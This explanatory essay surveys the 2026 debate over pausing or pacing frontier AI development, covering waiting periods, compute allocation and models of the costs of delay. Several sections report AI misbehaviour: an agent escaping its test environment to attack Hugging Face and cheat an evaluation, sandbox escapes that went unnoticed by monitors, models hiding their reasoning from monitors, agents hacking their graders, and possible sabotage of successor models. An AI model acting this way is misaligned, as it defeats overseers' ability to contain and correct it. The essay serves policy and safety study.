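# Preparing for AGI versus racing to build it

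## What do "preparing" and "racing" mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A few frontier companies, those that train the most capable AI models of their time, are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. For several years people inside and outside these companies have argued about how fast they should go. Some think developers should first finish the work needed to make AGI safe, and slow down if that work falls behind. Others reply that rivals would not wait, or that too much would be lost by waiting.

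There is no settled definition of AGI. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with a similar definition in an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), but added that arguing over the exact threshold can distract people from how much is happening. Researchers also differ widely. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, and Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than today's models do.

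The companies say they are close to AGI. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) concluded that "AGI" had become a marketing term. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) noted Altman's August estimate that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term and speaks of a "country of geniuses in a data center". He told Patel (2026), in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he expected this within one to three years. The argument over speed depends less on the exact date than it might seem, because it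 is about what should be in place before each more capable model, whatever people call it.

### Readiness work, racing, pauses and pacing

Preparing means holding off on more capable AI until the work needed to build or use it safely is done. This readiness work includes alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its makers intend. It also includes testing, oversight by people who can step in, and security to prevent both the theft of models and their escape from the systems that contain them. Society's defences need work too. Hospitals and banks, for instance, would need to repair their software before AI that is good at hacking becomes common.

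Racing means setting the pace of development to get or stay ahead of rivals, even when readiness work is unfinished. A company that moves quickly because its safety work is going well isn't necessarily racing, and companies that compete hard still do some readiness work. Preparing and racing conflict when a model is finished but its tests are not, and someone has to decide whether to delay the release or the remaining tests. Companies already face this decision if Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is right. He wrote in early September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported.

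A pause is a temporary halt to training or development. Pacing, in the strict sense, is deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses the word this way. Under its proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing more broadly, as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear within a country or worldwide, and the first option it lists is a temporary pause. People who favour "pacing" may therefore disagree about whether anyone should stop training.

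### Four ways to slow down

A company that promises to slow down could mean any of four things.

- It can delay a training run, the long computation that turns data into a new model. Until the run happens there is no model to use or misuse.
- It can delay internal deployment, which is the company's use of a finished model for its own work. Lifland and colleagues propose a rule of this kind: for AI research, companies could use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. A set time like this is a waiting period.
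- It can delay release, the point at which customers or the public get the model.
- It can shift staff or computing power from capabilities to safety. In another of their proposals, Lifland and colleagues would have each company spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that it publishes. That leaves about 5% for making models more capable, so the rule works as a compute cap, a limit on the share that capabilities research may take.

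Outsiders mostly see releases, so a delayed release can mislead them about the pace of a company's research. Suppose a company finishes training a model, Model A, on January 1 and announces that it will hold it back until July so that testers can look for dangers. On January 2, its own engineers start using Model A to write code, run experiments overnight and suggest which ideas to try next. With its help, they finish training Model B by the end of June. When the public gets Model A in July, the company is already using Model B to work on a third model. Newspapers have reported a six-month delay, and customers did wait that long, but the research did not slow down. It may even have sped up, since the chips that would have served customers were free for experiments.

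If the company starts training Model A six months later, Model B is probably delayed by about as much. If it instead trains Model A on time but keeps its engineers on an older model until July, Model B is also delayed, by an amount that depends on how useful Model A would have been to them. If it instead moves half the chips set aside for Model B to studying Model A, Model B is delayed and the company learns more about the model it already has. This last approach can still advance capabilities, because safety research sometimes makes models more capable as well. Lifland and colleagues assume in their modelling that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly, which would double the effective share for capabilities.

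A company can have stronger models than the public does. In August 2026, while Astra was still unreleased, Pachocki described it as the "Automated AI Research Intern" that OpenAI had wanted by September, according to Latent Space. On September 8, five days after Astra's public release, OpenAI revealed that a stronger unreleased system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. We don't know from this how much either model sped up OpenAI's own research, but anyone judging the company's pace by its public models would have been looking at weaker models than the ones it had internally.

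### Why the debate moved inside the companies

Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, weakens the case for checking models at release. Release long seemed the natural place for a check because much of the worry was about users, who might spread propaganda with a model or ask it for help with an attack, and customers can't do harm with a model they can't reach. But a model can also write code and run experiments for researchers, helping them get through more ideas in a month. The next model can then arrive sooner and be better at the same work, and the interval after that may be shorter still. All of this can happen before release, or without any release.

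In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were doing most of the programming at the largest AI developers, though four years earlier they could hardly produce one sensible line of code. By September, he thought progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. OpenAI had aimed for AI "research interns" by 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal.

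How strong the feedback will become is much less certain. The 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) granted that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up AI development, but they saw a real risk of it outpacing anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Some steps may be hard to speed up, because even when a model writes code in minutes, the experiment still takes time to run on the chips.

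Besides speed, the risk of sabotage is a reason to look at what happens inside AI companies. A model that takes part in AI research could, if it were capable enough and badly aligned, sabotage that research or shape the next model to serve its own ends. Lifland and colleagues see it as an advantage of a waiting period that it delays the point at which a model could do this. A waiting period would also reverse the order in Model A's story, because the public would get each model before the company's researchers could build on it, and society would have some time to respond.

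Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. The danger arose during a test inside the company, so a later release date would not have prevented it.

### The 2023 letter and what followed

Worry about an AI race dates back to at least 2017, when researchers drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, which called on developers to cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human existence. The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause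 was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among the signatories.

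No frontier company took up the pause, and no government imposed one. Some people who wanted AI to slow down had doubts about the pause. A writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out that OpenAI was perhaps the only lab able to train anything larger than GPT-4 within six months. The other labs could use the time to catch up, and OpenAI might then respond with a bigger training run than it had planned. The writer preferred audits before each dangerous training run, and thought the most important time to pause would be later, when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete.

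Readers of the post raised another objection, from Matthew Barnett. If chips and algorithms keep improving while a ban stops large training runs, lifting the ban could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities. People in the field call the unused potential that builds up a hardware overhang.

People still disagree about whether 2023 was too early for a pause. Amodei thinks it was, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Planned Obsolescence doubted the value of a six-month pause, but described 2023 as "an obvious golden age for alignment work" because researchers at last had models worth experimenting on. Amodei has the benefit of hindsight, but he also ran one of the companies that the signatories wanted to stop. For both,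 the value of a delay depends on what researchers could do with the time.

In 2026 the idea came back, this time from within the companies. Employees raised it in their July statement, and on September 12 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

### The range of positions

People in the debate fall along a scale, with those who would build as fast as possible at one end. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, comes close to this: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Altman wants to build fast with safeguards. OpenAI is one of the leading competitors, but he says it should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for a given use. Amodei wants to pace development, and would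 let embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, check that companies keep to that pace.

Others go further and would stop development until certain conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute took this position in its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which concerns AI far beyond human ability. The statement calls for a "prohibition" that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such a system safely and controllably, and strong public support. The furthest position is a legal ban, such as the one in the bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026.

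The distances between positions on this scale depend on how strictly they are applied. Altman's rule would hardly slow anyone down if applied loosely, but applied strictly it is itself a conditional pause, since a company that could not make its safety case would have to stop, for years if necessary. Much depends on who judges whether the case is good enough. A company that judges its own case can always find it sufficient when a rival is close behind. Amodei would have outside evaluators confirm the work, and the Future of Life Institute would wait for agreement from scientists in general and from the public.

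## Why do the readiness work before building AGI?

Most people who want AI developers to slow down, whether for weeks or for decades, rely on some version of the same argument. It has four premises:

1. The capabilities of AI models are growing faster than people's means to understand and control them.
2. Some of the failures that a very capable model could cause would be permanent.
3. Readiness work takes time, and more money shortens it only so far.
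4. If companies slowed down, they would spend the time on readiness work.

If all four claims are true, a company that goes at full speed will probably reach AGI before finishing the readiness work, and it may not get a second chance. But any one of them could be false. Someone might agree that capabilities are outrunning control and still oppose a slowdown, because they expect companies to spend the extra months selling more of their existing products.

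### Are capabilities outrunning control?

The best-known measure of AI capabilities is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task is estimated to take skilled people. The tasks are mostly in software. From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Time horizons roughly triple in a year at the older rate and grow tenfold at the newer one.

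Even people close to these measurements have guessed too low. In January 2026, when the best model could handle tasks of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that models would reach 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a new model had reached about twelve hours by early March. The twelve-hour estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model.

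METR's time horizons mostly cover work that a computer can check. Models do worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the pace of research inside one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Davidson's *Updates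 from METR report* (2026) treats the assessment as a strong sign that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but calls a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable" because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back later.

There is no equally simple measure of control. The best recent evidence is about monitoring, in which one AI model reads another's actions, and often its written reasoning, to catch it before it causes harm. In May 2026, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight could degrade. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

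*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is of little use if the model can do the hard part without writing it down.

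The institute also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of Mythos's total. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

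The premise holds for monitoring, at least against models whose coding and mathematics are improving this quickly. Models that are harder to monitor don't necessarily behave worse, but developers can't yet guarantee that they will behave well. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that oversight matters more because "alignment is not solved".

### Which failures would be permanent?

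Engineers can repair most software failures, and they have learned much of what they know about safety by doing so. In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if made carelessly but which regulators know how to test. He said the most powerful systems might, perhaps quite soon, be more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons. Aviation regulators learned a lot from crashes, but that method doesn't work when a single failure leaves no chance to learn from it.

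Some losses are permanent. To take a modest example, if thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the company can't get the copies back. The failure that worries people most is a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and can resist every attempt to stop them.

Nothing like that happened in 2026, and the incidents that did happen caused limited damage. This may mean that people are catching mistakes in time and learning from them. Amodei drew a different conclusion from the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a group of more capable agents with similar misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast is weakest in assuming that misalignment would stay the same as capabilities grew, because companies study these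 incidents and change how they train their models. But they may not have enough time to do this before much more capable models arrive.

### What does readiness work consist of?

Readiness work is easier to judge as a list of tasks than as a general wish for safety. The table gives one task for each kind of work and a possible standard for calling it complete. The entries on security and testing build on Amodei's June proposals for US law.

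| Kind of work | One concrete task | What "done" would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Find out why agents attack targets that nobody told them to attack, and change their training | The agents stop, even in situations unlike those in training, and researchers can explain why |
| Security | Protect a model's weights from theft | Hired attackers with a government's resources spend months trying to copy them and fail |
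| Testing | Have outsiders assess the risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research | The testers report on all four before the company's own staff start using the model |
| Oversight | Build monitors that notice a model breaking out of its sandbox | The newest model, told to get out unseen, sets off an alarm nearly every time |
| Society's defences | Repair the software that hospitals and banks run | They have installed the repairs before AI that can exploit the flaws is widely available |

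Developers and governments have not yet agreed on lines like these. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned in October that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and invited developers to help develop new ones.

The institute had just finished a small piece of readiness work itself. In August it reported that its agents had taken sustained action against real people during a hacking test. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind and said it would make three changes before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. By around October 1 it had made all three and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several teams worked on the changes, with help from Britain's cybersecurity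 agency. They knew what had gone wrong and had only their own systems to fix, and they finished between one and two months after the report.

Other tasks take longer. Amodei expects Congress to need several years to act on AI. A software fix helps a hospital only after someone there installs it. Alignment is harder to schedule because nobody knows which research will work. Some tasks also have to be repeated, because a monitor that catches one model may miss the next, as the sandbox tests suggest. A company that trains new models more often has less time to redo this work for each one.

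AI could shorten some of the readiness work. It is good at writing code, so it should help with software repairs, and companies also plan to use it for safety research. But when models designed tests for METR, which were meant as readiness work, the tests were useless. Training improves models fastest where a computer can check the answer, and a computer often can't check whether a safety test measures the right thing. For now, AI may therefore be speeding up capabilities more than safety. Models are improving so quickly, though, that I don't expect the METR result to hold for long.

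### What would you do with the extra time?

Amodei thinks this question had no good answer in 2023, when models were too weak to be worth studying, but that it has one now. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. Researchers can now watch an AI cheat or deceive, change its training and see whether it stops, rather than having to imagine such an AI. If slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants AI to be used.

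The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown" (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far more capable than people, even with AI helping them. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international deal. An earlier proposal from the group, described in Axios' *First look*, would delay such AI until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the proposal's writers, wanted the change to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

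Part of the gap comes from different goals, since greatly reducing a risk takes less work than being highly confident that it is gone. But the two sides also disagree about the problem itself. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small". He thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called this a theory of "operational excellence". He agreed that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but objected that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that the same will be true of much stronger ones.

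Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the situation to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He argued that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 isn't enough and that the driver has to stop. The comparison fits if there is no warning before the edge. But if there are warnings, and incidents like those of 2026 may be some, a slower driver has a better chance of braking in time.

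The value of a short delay also depends on how alignment research progresses. If each month of work reduces the risk a little, an extra year is valuable even if the full work takes ten. If there is little protection until someone finds a method that works, an extra year may achieve almost nothing unless the discovery comes within it. Amodei's proposals might not provide even a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that the shorter of his suggested waiting periods would cause a delay of about four months.

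#### Do researchers need stronger models?

Someone who opposes slowing down can use Amodei's argument about 2023 against him. If researchers could learn little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about AGI from today's models, and the quickest way to learn how to align AGI would be to build something closer to it.

Some readiness work does require stronger models, which is a reason to prefer pacing to a long halt. Under pacing, researchers still get stronger models, and they have longer to study each one. Even the plan for 2040 would have companies continue to scale up slowly. But researchers still have things to learn from the models they have. Agents already attack systems that nobody told them to attack and try to hack the software that grades them, and developers can't reliably prevent it. A stronger model would fail in new ways before anyone had understood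 the old failures. It might also be harder to study if it did more of its reasoning without writing it down.

#### Would companies use the time well?

A company that slows its capabilities research frees up chips. Lifland and colleagues point out that it can use them to earn money, most simply by serving more customers, or to do safety research. They therefore want rules on how companies divide their computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, includes a similar condition in its definition of pacing. Once automated AI research passed a danger threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources either to wider use of existing AI or to making further automation safer, including by strengthening society's defences.

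Current practice doesn't suggest that safety would get most of the spare chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites figures showing that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in one week of 2026. AISI did use its pause for the work it had promised, but it has no customers to serve and no rival about to overtake it. The premise that companies would give most of their spare chips to safety is only as strong as the rule or commitment that holds them to it.

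### Would more safety spending be enough?

If safety research is short of computing power, a company could give it more without slowing capabilities research, but it would have to use chips that now serve customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model to compare this option with taking chips from capabilities research.

In the model, a single company divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and the total doubles every six months. The company starts with AI that can automate coding and would take 18 months at full speed to reach AI that outperforms top experts. A regulator sets the shares to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control. It can't reduce service to customers beyond a set limit or delay any step in capability by more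 than 12 months.

Research speeds up with the square root of the computing power it gets, so halving its share leaves it at about 71% of its former speed. At any moment, the monthly risk of catastrophe is

risk = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger of having a model of the current capability in use for a month, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Moving more slowly means more months of exposure to h. The total danger from the steps themselves doesn't change, because the company takes the same steps in the end. The benefit of slowing is that S has longer to grow before each step, and S reduces both dangers. An increase in S of about 0.69 halves the risk from then on.

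Gan assumes that half of the normal growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, since a company learns some things by studying models in use. The other half scales with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Taking chips from customers for safety work reduces their service now but delays nothing. Taking them from capabilities research doesn't affect customers at first, but they wait longer for better models and for the chips that research would have released when it finished. Gan measures both effects in lost service and, in the main comparison, lets customers lose 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months. Spread evenly, that loss would allow a safety share of nearly 15%. Using more of the allowance early works better, because early knowledge reduces the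 risk at every later step.

Funding safety research this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or to 14% from a starting chance of 25%. The best rule tested that also cut capabilities research did less than one percentage point better.

This is a good argument for spending more on safety immediately, but a weaker one against slowing down. The starting figure of 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and isn't an estimate of the real risk. More importantly, Gan set the strength of safety research so that an initial 12-month pause would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, well below the 51% reached by using customers' chips. In the main comparison, the limit on lost service caps the delay at five and a half months. If people would accept losing more service to avoid a catastrophe, cutting capabilities research becomes more attractive, and this holds in the model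 too.

The model also leaves out much of the readiness work in the table. More chips for safety research don't give legislators more time to write a law or hospitals more time to install repairs. No one knows how much a given amount of research improves safety, either. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats any promise to limit both risk and delay as depending on this unknown.

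Whether a company should take chips for extra safety work from customers or from capabilities research depends on how it uses its chips today. Taking them from customers sacrifices less when capabilities research uses half the chips and customers can use all the chips that research later releases. The answer reverses once research uses more than about 64%. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, Gan finds that taking chips from capabilities research sacrifices less. A company in that position would make room for extra safety work by slowing its capabilities research.

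## What is lost by waiting?

Even if only one company could build AGI, and so had no competitors to race, it would still have reasons not to wait. People whom AGI might have saved would die during the delay. Society might also learn less about living with AI, and progress after a pause could be faster than it would have been without one.

### The cost of a year's delay

Amodei wants AI to advance more slowly, but he expects it to cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

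About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's roughly 8 billion. Suppose AGI would end all these deaths at once, unless it caused a catastrophe that killed everyone. During a year's delay, 60 million people would die, but each percentage point cut from the chance of catastrophe would save 80 million lives on average. For people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts that chance by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is lower if the risk stays high, because some of the 60 million would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk is still 50% after the delay, the threshold is about 0.4 points.

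A shorter delay causes a proportionally smaller loss. The four months that Gould and Bostock calculated for one of Amodei's waiting periods would have to cut the risk by about 0.25 points to make up for the loss.

Whether a year of readiness work could reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points depends mostly on how large the risk is to begin with. Someone who puts it at 10% only has to believe that the work would remove about a thirteenth of it. At 1%, the work would have to remove three quarters. Below 0.75%, a year's delay isn't worthwhile on these assumptions, even if the work removes all of the risk.

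In practice the benefits would arrive slowly, since new medicines need trials and then have to reach patients. This need not lower the threshold. Suppose deaths fall evenly to zero over the 20 years after AGI arrives. If AGI comes a year later, each of those years has 3 million more deaths than it would have had, again 60 million in total. The threshold does fall if the benefits are held up by something that doesn't depend on AGI. If patients have to wait for clinics that will open in 2040 either way, getting the medicine a year earlier saves nobody. The threshold also falls if AGI prevents only some deaths. If it prevents a third of them, the threshold is about 0.25 points.

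Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the threshold too. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AGI cured their diseases without stopping ageing, they might gain ten years each, while a catastrophe would take about 40 years from the average person. The threshold would then be about 0.2 percentage points. But if AGI also made old people young again, everyone would have the same long life to lose, and the threshold would return to 0.75 points.

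These are averages, and the harm from waiting falls mainly on people who are old or ill. A healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country has a yearly risk of death below 0.1%, so even a small gain in safety would justify a year's delay for them. Someone with a 10% chance of dying this year would need a safety gain of about ten percentage points to justify the same delay.

Counting future generations lowers the threshold most. If a catastrophe would also prevent the lives of 80 billion people not yet born, 60 million deaths are less than 0.07% of the loss. With a trillion future people, the figure is about 0.006%. Waiting still carries a risk on this view, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those background dangers against the risk of AGI itself. If they amount to 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile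 as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of success by at least that much. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers what timing would be best for people now alive. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability, though he doesn't distinguish it sharply from AGI. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette.

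His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 more years on average. With it, he assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

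This holds for any risk below about 97%. The figure is less alarming than it looks, because nobody has to choose between building AGI now and never building it. It is so high because, in an average, a small chance of a very long life can outweigh a large chance of death. Few people would accept such a gamble with their own lives.

In the next model, society can wait while safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually short and rarely as long as ten years, because waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses at a rate between those extremes.

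These results depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, which gives them an average of 40 years left. That would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Real death rates are low for most people now alive and rise as they age, so his model overstates how much is lost by waiting over the next few years. The table shows the results of his formula for an initial risk of 20%, first with his death rate and then with the current one.

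| Yearly reduction in risk from safety work | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because people alive now would age during the wait, and more of them would die each year. Even so, an argument for waiting less than a year becomes an argument for waiting about a decade.

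Bostrom adds that a longer wait is better if people care less about the distant future, since most of the 1,400 years then count for little, or if they are averse to gambling with the life they already have. An earlier launch is better if life after AGI would be much better as well as longer, or if the worst off are given extra weight, since they have less to lose and often less time left.

#### Where in the process to pause

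Bostrom's main advice is about when to pause. He divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, AGI doesn't exist yet, and researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, a company has a system capable of AGI but hasn't deployed it at scale, so researchers can test the real system and use it to help with safety work. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress in this phase for some weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns.

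If so, a month of delay in the second phase reduces the risk more than a month in the first. In many of his scenarios it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases it is even best to speed up the first phase, so that the more productive safety work starts sooner.

The length of the pause should depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The tests are crude, and a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. The tests still help, because society can launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures.

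This advice depends on AGI being fairly safe while it stays inside the company. In Bostrom's model, the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch. He does allow ordinary death rates to rise once AGI is near, for instance because weaker AI helps people make weapons. But the July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, and a model doing AI research could sabotage its successors before any launch. If much of the danger comes from training and internal deployment, hurrying through the first phase means facing that danger with less preparation. A pause in the second phase would also have to restrict the company's own use of the model, or capabilities would keep growing during the pause.

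In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also leaves future generations to later work, though counting them would probably change the answer more than any of his refinements. On the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that people care about their children's lives and the world not ending, as well as their own years of life. On families, Bostrom replied that the young also love their parents and grandparents, so the effects of these ties may roughly cancel out. That doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which many people hold without any theory of future generations.

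### How much risk is growth worth?

AGI could also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when rapid progress in AI should continue and when it should stop. In his model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year it runs, and a planner who cares about everyone's welfare decides how long to run it.

Suppose the planner can stop at any time and keep the wealth gained so far. Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a chance d of losing everything. It is worth running while

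g > d × v

where v is the value of a year of life divided by the value of a year's consumption. As people get richer, another purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so v rises until the planner stops.

With growth of 10% a year, a 1% yearly risk of extinction and a starting v of 6, the planner stops when v reaches 10. If doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, that takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%. If doubling their income instead cuts that value to a quarter, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

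Bostrom, summarizing Jones's work, confirms that the result is highly sensitive to this assumption and reports that the planner accepts far more risk if AI lowers death rates. People who hardly notice another rise in income may still badly want another decade of life. The case against waiting therefore depends much more on medical gains than on economic growth, at least for people who are already well off.

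In Jones's model, the planner chooses when to stop, but waiting doesn't make the AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses that improve safety. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, which had returned answers that were better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. After the correction, a pause was the best choice in some cases. A small change to such a model can reverse its result, so these models are better for showing what a decision depends on than for making it.

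Societies already accept delays that lead to deaths. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a vaccine would have prevented, and the ban may well have been a mistake. Delaying AGI could be a similar mistake on a larger scale, which is a good reason to ask what each month of delay would achieve.

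### Does society prepare by using each model?

OpenAI has long argued for releasing AI gradually, because people learn what a model can do by using it, and small steps give schools, employers and legislators time to adjust. On this view, delaying a release can leave society less prepared, because if a company holds its models back and then releases a much stronger one, everyone has to adjust at once.

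Waiting can mean losing the chance to learn from weaker systems. Banks can't easily prepare for an AI they have never tried, and outside users find faults that a company's own testers miss. Bostrom lists this lost chance among the ways a pause could backfire.

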